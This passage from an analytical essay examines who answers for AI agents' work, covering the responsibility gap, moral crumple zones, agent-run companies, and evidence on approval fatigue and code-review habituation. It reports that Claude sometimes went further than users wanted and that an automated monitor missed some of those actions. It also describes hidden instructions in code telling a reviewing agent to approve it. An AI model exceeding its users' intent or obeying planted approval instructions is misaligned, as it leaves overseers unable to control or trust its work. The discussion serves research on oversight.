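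The conclusion also requires that naming an owner have no other useful effect. But an engineer who expects to answer for a run might, for example, set tighter limits before starting it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known version of the argument about knowledge and control in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). A machine's manufacturer or operator is traditionally held responsible for what it does because they can predict its behaviour and intervene. Matthias argued that this becomes unfair once machines learn as they operate, since nobody can fully predict them even in principle. Society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible. The retailer's agent may not learn overnight in his sense, but the engineer could not have predicted its choices either.

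One reply is that the law often makes people pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. In many countries this rule, called strict liability, applies to manufacturers of defective products and keepers of dangerous animals. Even careful employers likewise pay for harm their employees do at work. The usual justification is that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs, and is often best placed to reduce them. That is a good reason for the retailer to compensate the customer, but a poor one for punishing the engineer, who earns nothing extra from the agent and cannot spread the cost of a mistake over thousands of sales.

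Another reply is that the engineer can be answerable for the run without being to blame for it. That is fair in principle, but it depends on her manager treating the two as separate, which a company under pressure from angry customers may not do.

The engineer also had some control. She chose to start the agent, and she could have limited its permissions or told it to pause before changing any settings. Someone who releases the handbrake of a car on a hill is to blame for where the car ends up, even though they can't steer it afterwards. Philosophers call this "tracing" because it traces blame back to an earlier choice. It works well if the choice was really hers. But if the retailer told all its engineers to run agents overnight and a platform team set the default permissions, managers and the platform team had most of the control.

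As agents become more autonomous, the remaining human control concentrates in the people who decide to deploy them and set their limits, and an artifact's named owner may not be one of those people.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person working most closely with it can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares this role to that of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

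One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and it crashed less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Much of the later discussion was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that because of automation, pilots had little practice at this kind of flying, and then had to take over at the hardest moment.

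The engineer's position is similar in one respect, since the agent does the routine work and she has to take over once something has gone wrong. But she had far more say than the pilots in whether to use the automation. Elish's cases also show that this pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

The pilots of flight 447 attracted blame because they were closest to the failure, not because a register listed them as owners. A company without named owners will probably also look for someone to blame, and the engineer is the obvious candidate. A register could even protect her if it named the manager who approved overnight runs. Elish's work is therefore a strong argument against naming whoever is nearest, but a weaker one against naming an owner at all.

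### How a named owner can make a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, sees a problem with human oversight even before anything fails. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise the use of flawed algorithms without fixing them.

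The same could happen at the retailer. Suppose its managers are deciding whether to let agents change access settings, and the head of security objects. Someone proposes naming an owner for every change, and the objection is dropped. If the owners never examine the changes, naming them has made things worse, because the retailer has accepted a risk it might otherwise have refused and the owners can be blamed for any harm that results.

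Green would put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, then submit both to democratic review before using the algorithm. A company could adopt the first half of this without much difficulty. Before relying on named owners, it would test whether they notice bad changes.

Green's criticism applies most strongly to schemes that add only a name. Most defenders of ownership want more than that. LLVM requires contributors to read what they submit and answer questions about it, and the EU's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training and authority. These requirements are meant to give owners knowledge and control, but requiring that someone have time and authority does not guarantee that they get either.

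### Dividing responsibility among many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. Blaming whoever is at the top may be unfair to someone who had little to do with the decision, while blaming everyone collectively lets each individual off lightly. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed, and to excuse them only to the extent that they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

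Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, apply a similar idea to agents. They argue that harm often results from a combination of parts, each of which passed its own safety review. No single party designed the combination, so no single party should carry all the responsibility. They measure each party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

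*contribution of p = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if p's decisions had been neutralised)*

A party's share is proportional to this number, but only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The test is what a well-informed person in that role should have expected, so a party can't avoid its share by staying uninformed.

As an invented example, suppose the overnight run had an 80% chance of exposing customers' data.

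| Party | What it could have done | Chance of harm then | Contribution | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Limited the agent to sample data | 50% | 0.3 | Yes |
| Security team | Blocked agents from changing access settings | 20% | 0.6 | Yes |
| Agent's developer | Made the agent ask before widening access | 50% | 0.3 | No |

The security team's share of the responsibility is twice the engineer's. The developer has none, on the assumption, perhaps a generous one, that it could not have foreseen the problem. Any remaining responsibility belongs to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards, monitoring or compensation schemes.

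The formulas don't determine how large that remainder is. The engineer and the security team could have shares of one third and two thirds, or 10% and 20% with 70% left for institutions, and both splits would satisfy all the conditions. The probabilities are also hard to obtain, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Hu and colleagues call the measure a theoretical anchor and suggest approximating it from logs, replays and controlled tests, so they want systems to record provenance from the start.

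Their experiments address the narrower problem of predicting failure. On four benchmarks, monitors that read an agent's log partway through a task predicted failure much better than chance, which could help a company stop a run before it does harm. But predicting that a run will fail does not show whose fault it is. In one example, a web-browsing agent makes a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through a task. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the developer of a search skill, who they say did not set proper boundaries, but the monitor did not calculate that attribution.

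Dividing responsibility also does little for the customer, who should not have to work out the percentages before anyone deals with her complaint. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. The law can already reconcile these concerns through joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from one wrongdoer, who then has to recover the others' shares. The customer needs one party that must respond to her, and the retailer can be that party without deciding in advance that the engineer was at fault.

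### Replacing human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that coding agents have made human review redundant for most changes. If people must approve the code that agents write, he expects the approvals to become rubber stamps and the review queue to grow with the agents' output. He proposes that independent agents review the code instead, with people stepping in only when the agents are uncertain or a change crosses a risk threshold.

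He relies on three kinds of evidence:

- Human review is expensive. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and authors often wait more than a day for comments.
- It is not very good at finding serious faults. Monperrus cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic, and are more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable.
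- Agents have improved very quickly. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best systems went from solving under 2% to over 70% in about two years.

The evidence for replacing reviewers is less direct than this suggests. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix a problem somebody has already described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has reported. Monperrus also cites research that found agents' review comments about as good as those of trained people, but matching people is a low standard if they miss most deep errors. He presents no new experiment and says the field still needs a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers.

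He also acknowledges that agents built on similar models may share blind spots, so one may approve a mistake that another tends to make. He adds that a malicious contributor could hide instructions in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and there is no complete defence against this. He suggests requiring several different reviewers to agree, which should help more with blind spots than with a determined attacker.

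Agents have kept improving, so Monperrus may well be right that they find more defects than people do, but that wouldn't settle who answers for the defects they miss. He replies that companies already let automated tests block or release software without making a person responsible for each result. But someone in the company chose those tests and can change them. Monperrus also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, and for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. His argument weakens the case for requiring people to read every line more than the case for ownership.

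### Liability and insurance

Sceptics who want to protect individual employees usually prefer to make the organisation pay, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. An insurer can compensate victims even if the company has run out of money, and it can charge more for agents with broad permissions or refuse to cover them. The company would have a financial reason to restrict its agents even if it could not identify a careless employee.

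Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, though, and agents that work unsupervised have a short record. A company with generous cover may also take less care. Insurance only pays for the consequences, and somebody still has to tell the customer what happened and withdraw the import job's access to her data. The retailer therefore needs people with those duties even if it promises never to punish them for an agent's mistakes.

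### Companies run by agents

Argentina and Delaware are considering laws that would let an agent run a company with its own legal identity. Supporters see this as a way to give victims someone to sue. Critics fear it would protect the people who profit from the agent.

In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a bill to create "non-human corporations" that could sign contracts and hold assets, with human shareholders optional, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous type would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The representative could easily become a moral crumple zone,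 signing for decisions an agent had made. In late September the proposal was still a bill, and experts consulted by the news agency EFE said it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

Delaware's version is a temporary trial of what it calls an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Neither is neutral, since Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would chair the committee that admits companies to the trial.

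The Delaware House of Representatives' June draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), gives each AIC a single owner, called its member, and an agent that manages it. The agent must document every action in a signed record. The law would presume that the agent and the AIC know whatever the agent can derive from its training, and that the agent intended any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. This answers Matthias neatly, because an AIC could not easily escape liability by arguing that no human knew what was happening, but the presumption does not extend to the member.

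The member would generally not be liable for what the AIC does, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. That would mean having enough capital for its business and at least the minimum cash set by the Secretary of State. The protection would not cover a member who used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or who allowed business they should have known was outside its stated purpose.

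Suppose the retailer set up an AIC with $100,000 to deal with suppliers, and its agent's mistaken email cost a supplier $400,000. If the retailer had run the agent itself, the supplier could have tried to recover the full loss from the retailer. The supplier might get only $100,000 from the AIC. But the draft is unclear, because it also requires members to add money whenever an AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. On a strict reading, the supplier's claim would itself leave the AIC short of capital, and the retailer would have to make up the difference. The retailer would then have little of the protection the draft plainly intends to provide.

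The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the protection as the same kind of limited liability that owners of traditional companies have. But a traditional company has human managers, whom courts can hold personally liable for their own wrongdoing. An agent has no money or freedom to lose. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could use legal personhood to shift liability onto agents, and point out that existing liability and company law can hold people accountable for what agents do.

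On October 26, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the state's proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature as of November 19. It adds that under the bill, many of the records companies give to regulators would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The trial's committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the end of the trial, but could decide whether to publish anything sooner.

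## Can an owner's attention keep up with an agent's output?

An owner needs time to look at artifacts to explain and correct them, whoever pays for the damage. An owner with four hours a day for review could spend 20 minutes on each of 12 artifacts, two minutes on each of 120, or 12 seconds on each of 1,200. Two overnight runs like the retailer's would produce 12 artifacts, and twenty would produce 120.

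### Minutes per artifact

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a ten-minute routine for reviewing an agent's pull request. The reviewer spends the first two minutes on the list of changed files and the size of the change, then checks for weakened tests and duplicated code, and finally follows the most important piece of logic from start to finish. At that pace, an owner can review 24 pull requests in four hours. An owner with 120 would have two minutes for each, enough only to look at the file list and the size of the change.

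Reviewing all 120 artifacts properly would take 20 hours, so an owner with four hours can review a fifth of them properly or all of them badly. Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the volume keeps growing. Naito (2026) calculates in *Flow-by-Flow* that at 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' time would offset about 2.6 years of growth.

Naito's model is theoretical and applies to places like patent offices, which can't control how much people submit. Open-source projects are in a similar position. The retailer can start fewer runs, though it would lose some of the benefit of having agents.

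Some evidence on what happens when reviewers have less time comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Owners can spend more time on riskier artifacts. With 120 artifacts, an owner could spend 15 minutes on each of the 12 riskiest and still have about half a minute for each of the others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 77% said they already looked more closely when an agent asked for permission to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A reviewer with that habit might have caught the retailer's access setting if the agent had asked for permission. But an owner has to recognise a risky artifact before giving it more time, and a dangerous change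 can be one line long.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Even owners who have time to review an agent's work can miss errors because of approval fatigue or automation bias. Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and it can affect the first request of the day. Asking fewer questions should therefore reduce approval fatigue, but it may do little about automation bias.

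Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents encourage both, and that people who oversee agents for long periods also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, long before the pilots of flight 447 had to take over with little practice at flying by hand. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

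Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." People probably overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

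### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people catch a bad request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

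Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would still have let 110 through.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Approval fatigue is still the most natural explanation for the drop, but it can't explain why more than four in five testers approved the command when they had barely begun.

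People may do better at work than they did in the test. The testers might have been more careful if they had risked losing their own code and had to answer for any damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. It says that customers on its business plans who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

Auto mode has weaknesses too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Usually it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than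 constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

People were much more alert in an independent experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or deny all 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these on average, or about 68% excluding a fairly harmless phone call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 allowed.

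The task was easier than the one Anthropic's testers faced because the descriptions were in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests were bad. An owner whose agents overstep once in several hundred actions gets far less practice at rejecting bad requests.

Yan also tried having a model handle the routine requests. For a second group of 44 people, the model allowed eight actions to run and sent them the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. Although most of the requests they saw deserved a refusal, these people blocked only 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the group that reviewed every request. Filtering might help more over a full working day, when there is more fatigue to relieve.

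### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users rejected 3% of requests for permission to take a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, according to data Anthropic published.

Perhaps people pay more attention when a decision seems worth their time. A plan is also easier to judge, because users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a single command may reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises any code inside the script. If this explanation is right, owners might do better to approve plans instead of single outputs.

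But the rejection rates don't measure how well people were checking. If 3% of the requests were bad and users rejected exactly those, they would have done a perfect job. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans or approved commands were bad.

The 3% also leaves out people who have stopped looking at requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In the study of setup scripts and similar problems, failures of user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often skipping the requests is harmless.

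### Reviewers who approve more over time

Code review should be a better test of ownership than permission requests, because reviewers can see the finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in public GitHub projects. They submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months, ending in July 2025. The study divided the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

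| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate stayed at 27% to 30% for the first four tenths and then rose unevenly. Reviews also took longer to arrive, with the median delay rising from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

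In January 2025, reviewers' approval rate was 31% for agents' code and 38% for human-written code in the same projects. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29%, while the rate for agents' code had risen to about ten percentage points above that. Reviewers had therefore not simply become more lenient about all code. However, the increase was clear only for GitHub Copilot. For the other three agents with enough data, it was small enough to be due to chance.

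Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers had learned that agents' code was usually good, so they were right to approve more of it.
- Their workload had grown, which would explain the delays, and they dealt with the backlog by approving more.
- They had become habituated. After many approvals without trouble, they no longer looked closely.

They favour habituation, mainly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They would expect someone with well-founded trust to approve more but inspect just as carefully. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write, however carefully she reads, and someone with good reason to trust an agent can reasonably spend less time checking it.

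Most importantly, nobody measured whether the code got better over those seven months, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The agents received updates during 2025, and if they improved, even a perfectly careful reviewer would have approved more of their work.

Other evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers said they were more willing to spend time on a change if it had a limited scope, good evidence that it worked and someone who would look after it later.

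### Code that nobody else reviews

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. AI agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the pull requests that did have a review.

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the counts imply that people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% of their comments on human-written ones.

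*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that when people submitted code they had written with an agent, 79% of the accepted pull requests had no comment or review from another person. The figure was about 20% for code written without AI, and below 2% when the agent submitted the code from its own account.

Part of this comes from how reviews are counted. The retailer's engineer's comments on the agent's code count as outside review if the agent submits it, but her own reading doesn't count if she submits the same code under her name. People may also have used agents for easier tasks, which Gao and colleagues did not rule out. Still, for most of these accepted changes, any human check on record depended on the person who submitted them, which is a problem for sign-off if that person did not read the code either.

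Thorough review was already uncommon for human-written code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Khelifi and colleagues found the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### How the code turned out

Lighter review could be reasonable if agents' code causes few problems. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the same collection of pull requests as Yu and colleagues to check how often projects reversed a change within 90 days of accepting it. They reversed 11.5% of human-written changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

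On this measure, reviewers had good reason to trust Codex more than Devin. Those who came to approve more of Copilot's work also had some reason to do so, since its accepted changes lasted about as well as people's. But Kraishan did not test whether Copilot improved over the period. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody noticed, and all the agents were 2025 versions.

Some faults, such as duplicated code, take much longer to cause trouble. If a date-reading function exists in two places, a programmer may fix a bug in one and miss the other. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for new code that did the same job as code a project already had. For each pull request, they took the new function that most resembled an existing one and scored the similarity. The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. These scores measure resemblance, not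 the share of code that was redundant, and they come from 617 pull requests in a single project.

Across a larger set of Python projects, reviewers' comments were more neutral or positive in tone on agents' code than on human-written code. Huang and colleagues suspect that the code looks plausible enough to hide the duplication. They may be right, but people may also be less inclined to get angry at a machine. GitHub goes too far when it cites this study as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) provides more direct evidence that approval is a poor guide to quality. The researchers examined 1,210 bug fixes by agents that projects had accepted, and found that many introduced new quality problems, some of them severe.

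People can miss faults even when they think they are checking properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective in a way the available tests did not catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. An owner's confidence, or a log of the tests they ran, is therefore weak evidence that they would have caught a fault.

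### Telling warranted trust from a rubber stamp

Trust in an agent is warranted if there is good evidence that its faults are rare or minor enough for the amount of checking its work gets. An owner can therefore approve the work of an agent that deserves trust without really examining it. That may be a sensible use of time, but the approval adds no information about the artifact.

A rising approval rate doesn't show whether an owner has good reason to trust the agent more or is paying less attention. For example, an owner might review 100 changes before the rate rises and 100 after, without ever refusing a good one. The rise could mean that the agent made fewer bad changes or that the owner missed more of them.

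| | Bad changes | Bad changes refused | Approval rate | Bad changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 24 | 76% | 6 |
| After, if the agent improved | 10 | 8 | 92% | 2 |
| After, if the owner paid less attention | 30 | 8 | 92% | 22 |

To tell the last two rows apart, the retailer would need to know how much of the agent's work is bad and how much of that bad work the owners catch. It could estimate the first by giving independent reviewers plenty of time to examine a random sample of artifacts without seeing the owners' decisions. Repeating this every few months would show whether the agent was improving, which the study of 400 reviewers could not establish.

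For the second, it could plant known faults, as in Anthropic's test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and call them "canaries". They should include subtle errors as well as obvious ones, and someone has to remove any the owner misses. Useful results would also take a while. Planting 40 faults at one per working day would take two months, and if the owner caught 20 of them, the true catch rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

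Mitchell and colleagues also suggest warning signs that are easier to track. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the work becomes more complex. Owners may disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Any of these could also happen because an owner rightly trusts the agent, so they are better for choosing whom to test than for judging anyone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting this data amounts to workplace surveillance and that employers could use it to rate staff. If the retailer rewarded longer reviews, some people would probably leave the page open without reading it.

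Testing whether owners can keep up with agents is better than waiting for accidents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can check them, and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything fails. There is also little field research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks and indirect measures.

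The number of faults an owner misses can grow even when the owner has good reason to trust each artifact. Suppose an owner receives 12 artifacts a day, 10% of them are bad, and the owner catches 80% of the bad ones. About one bad artifact gets through every four days. Now suppose the agent becomes ten times more reliable but produces 1,200 artifacts a day, and the owner, with 12 seconds for each, catches only 20% of the bad ones. Between nine and ten now get through every day. The retailer could probably tolerate that many clumsy summary reports, but not that many settings that exposed customers' data.

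## Does putting a name on work make people more careful?

None of the testers in Anthropic's study had to answer for the dangerous command, and most of them approved it. An owner who expects to be questioned later might check more carefully. The retailer's engineer might limit the agent to sample data before starting it, or refuse to pass on code she doesn't understand. In that case, naming her would change what she does before an artifact causes any harm.

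A name is also useful after a mistake, because the supplier and the security team know whom to ask, even if the owner never opened the log. That may get the mistake corrected sooner, but it doesn't prevent it. If the name only helps people assign blame, the owner can easily become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

### Accountability and automation bias

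Some of the most direct evidence comes from simulated flights, which Skitka describes in *Automation*. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall than those without one, because the aid was usually right.

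Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used this kind of simulation to test whether accountability reduces such errors. They told some groups of students that they would later have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response speed or their tracking of the target, depending on the group. Another group had nothing to justify. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed less bad advice. Answering for speed or tracking did not bring the same benefit. If the engineer's manager only asks how soon the import job will be fixed, making her accountable may not improve her checking.

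Airline pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights with similar traps in *Automation Bias*. Imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance did check the automation more, but the experimenters hadn't created that feeling, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel responsible. Pilots probably already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. The same could be true of experienced engineers.

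A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

Accountability can therefore reduce automation bias, at least among students. But the sessions were short, and the accountable students had good reason to expect questions about their work. An owner who has approved agents' work for months without being asked about it has much less reason to expect them.

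### What kind of questions the owner expects

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on many kinds of judgement. They found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. It is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically if they learn about it before they form an opinion, and if they expect to explain themselves to an audience that:

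- has views they don't know;
- wants an accurate answer;
- cares how they reached the decision, and not only how it turned out;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People tend to tell an audience what it wants to hear when they know what that is, and once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they did.

*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which professionals from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Making them accountable could lead them to emphasise whatever the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information.

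The engineer's situation meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. She knows that her manager wants a fast import job, and he will probably ask about the run only if something breaks, after she has approved the code. The retailer could do better by having a security specialist pick a few approved artifacts at random each month and ask the owners how they checked them. If owners knew about this in advance, it would meet most of the conditions, though nobody seems to have tested it on people who answer for agents. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends controlled field trials before anyone relies on it to improve analysts' work.

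### Signing at the top of a form

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues published two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurer in which people seemed to report more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. They suggested that signing first made people think about ethics before they had a chance to cheat. Governments around the world tried to use the idea.

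*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) later reported six studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. One study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, compared with 101 in the original. All five of the original researchers co-authored the paper. It also reported that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance experiment had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began.

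In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines behavioural research, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The reported mileages were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000, with none higher, a pattern real drivers would not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September. Data Colada's *Clusterfake*, published in 2023, presented evidence of tampering in the first laboratory experiment too.

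The dispute was about where to sign, so none of this shows that signatures are useless. Kristal and colleagues say they do not have enough evidence to compare signing with not signing. A later experiment, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, comes closer to making that comparison. In it, 21,506 people played a tax game for real money, some after one of 21 honesty oaths and some with no oath. Ten of the oaths increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

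A promise can change behaviour, but the wording matters, and about half the oaths had no clear effect. A sign-off that says "I have read every line" might work better than the Developer Certificate of Origin, which does not mention reading the code. But the people in the tax game knew the truth and only had to decide whether to report it, whereas an engineer who approves a faulty import job usually doesn't know it is faulty. An oath might make her less willing to say she checked it when she hadn't, but she would still need time to check.

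### Code ownership and bugs

Software researchers have studied ownership for years, but they usually measure it by who wrote the code, not by who answers for it. The best-known study is *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, published in 2011 by Microsoft researchers Bird, Nagappan and colleagues. For each component of Windows Vista and Windows 7, they calculated the share of changes made by its main contributor and counted the minor contributors, those who each made less than 5% of the changes. Components tended to fail more often when they had many minor contributors and less often when they had a dominant one.

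Several of the same researchers had already compared Vista with two open-source projects. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) found a relationship between ownership and quality in all three, but it was weaker in the Eclipse programming tool than in Vista, and weakest in the Firefox browser.

Later replications disagreed about how far the result extends:

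- Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, confirmed it for four Microsoft products, including Office. Files without a strong owner had about six times as many bugs on average. Even so, a model using only ownership data found well under half of the files with bugs in most of the products.
- Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, studied seven open-source Java systems. Even with the most favourable way of measuring, fewer than half of the systems showed a significant correlation, and the size of a module was a better guide to its faults.
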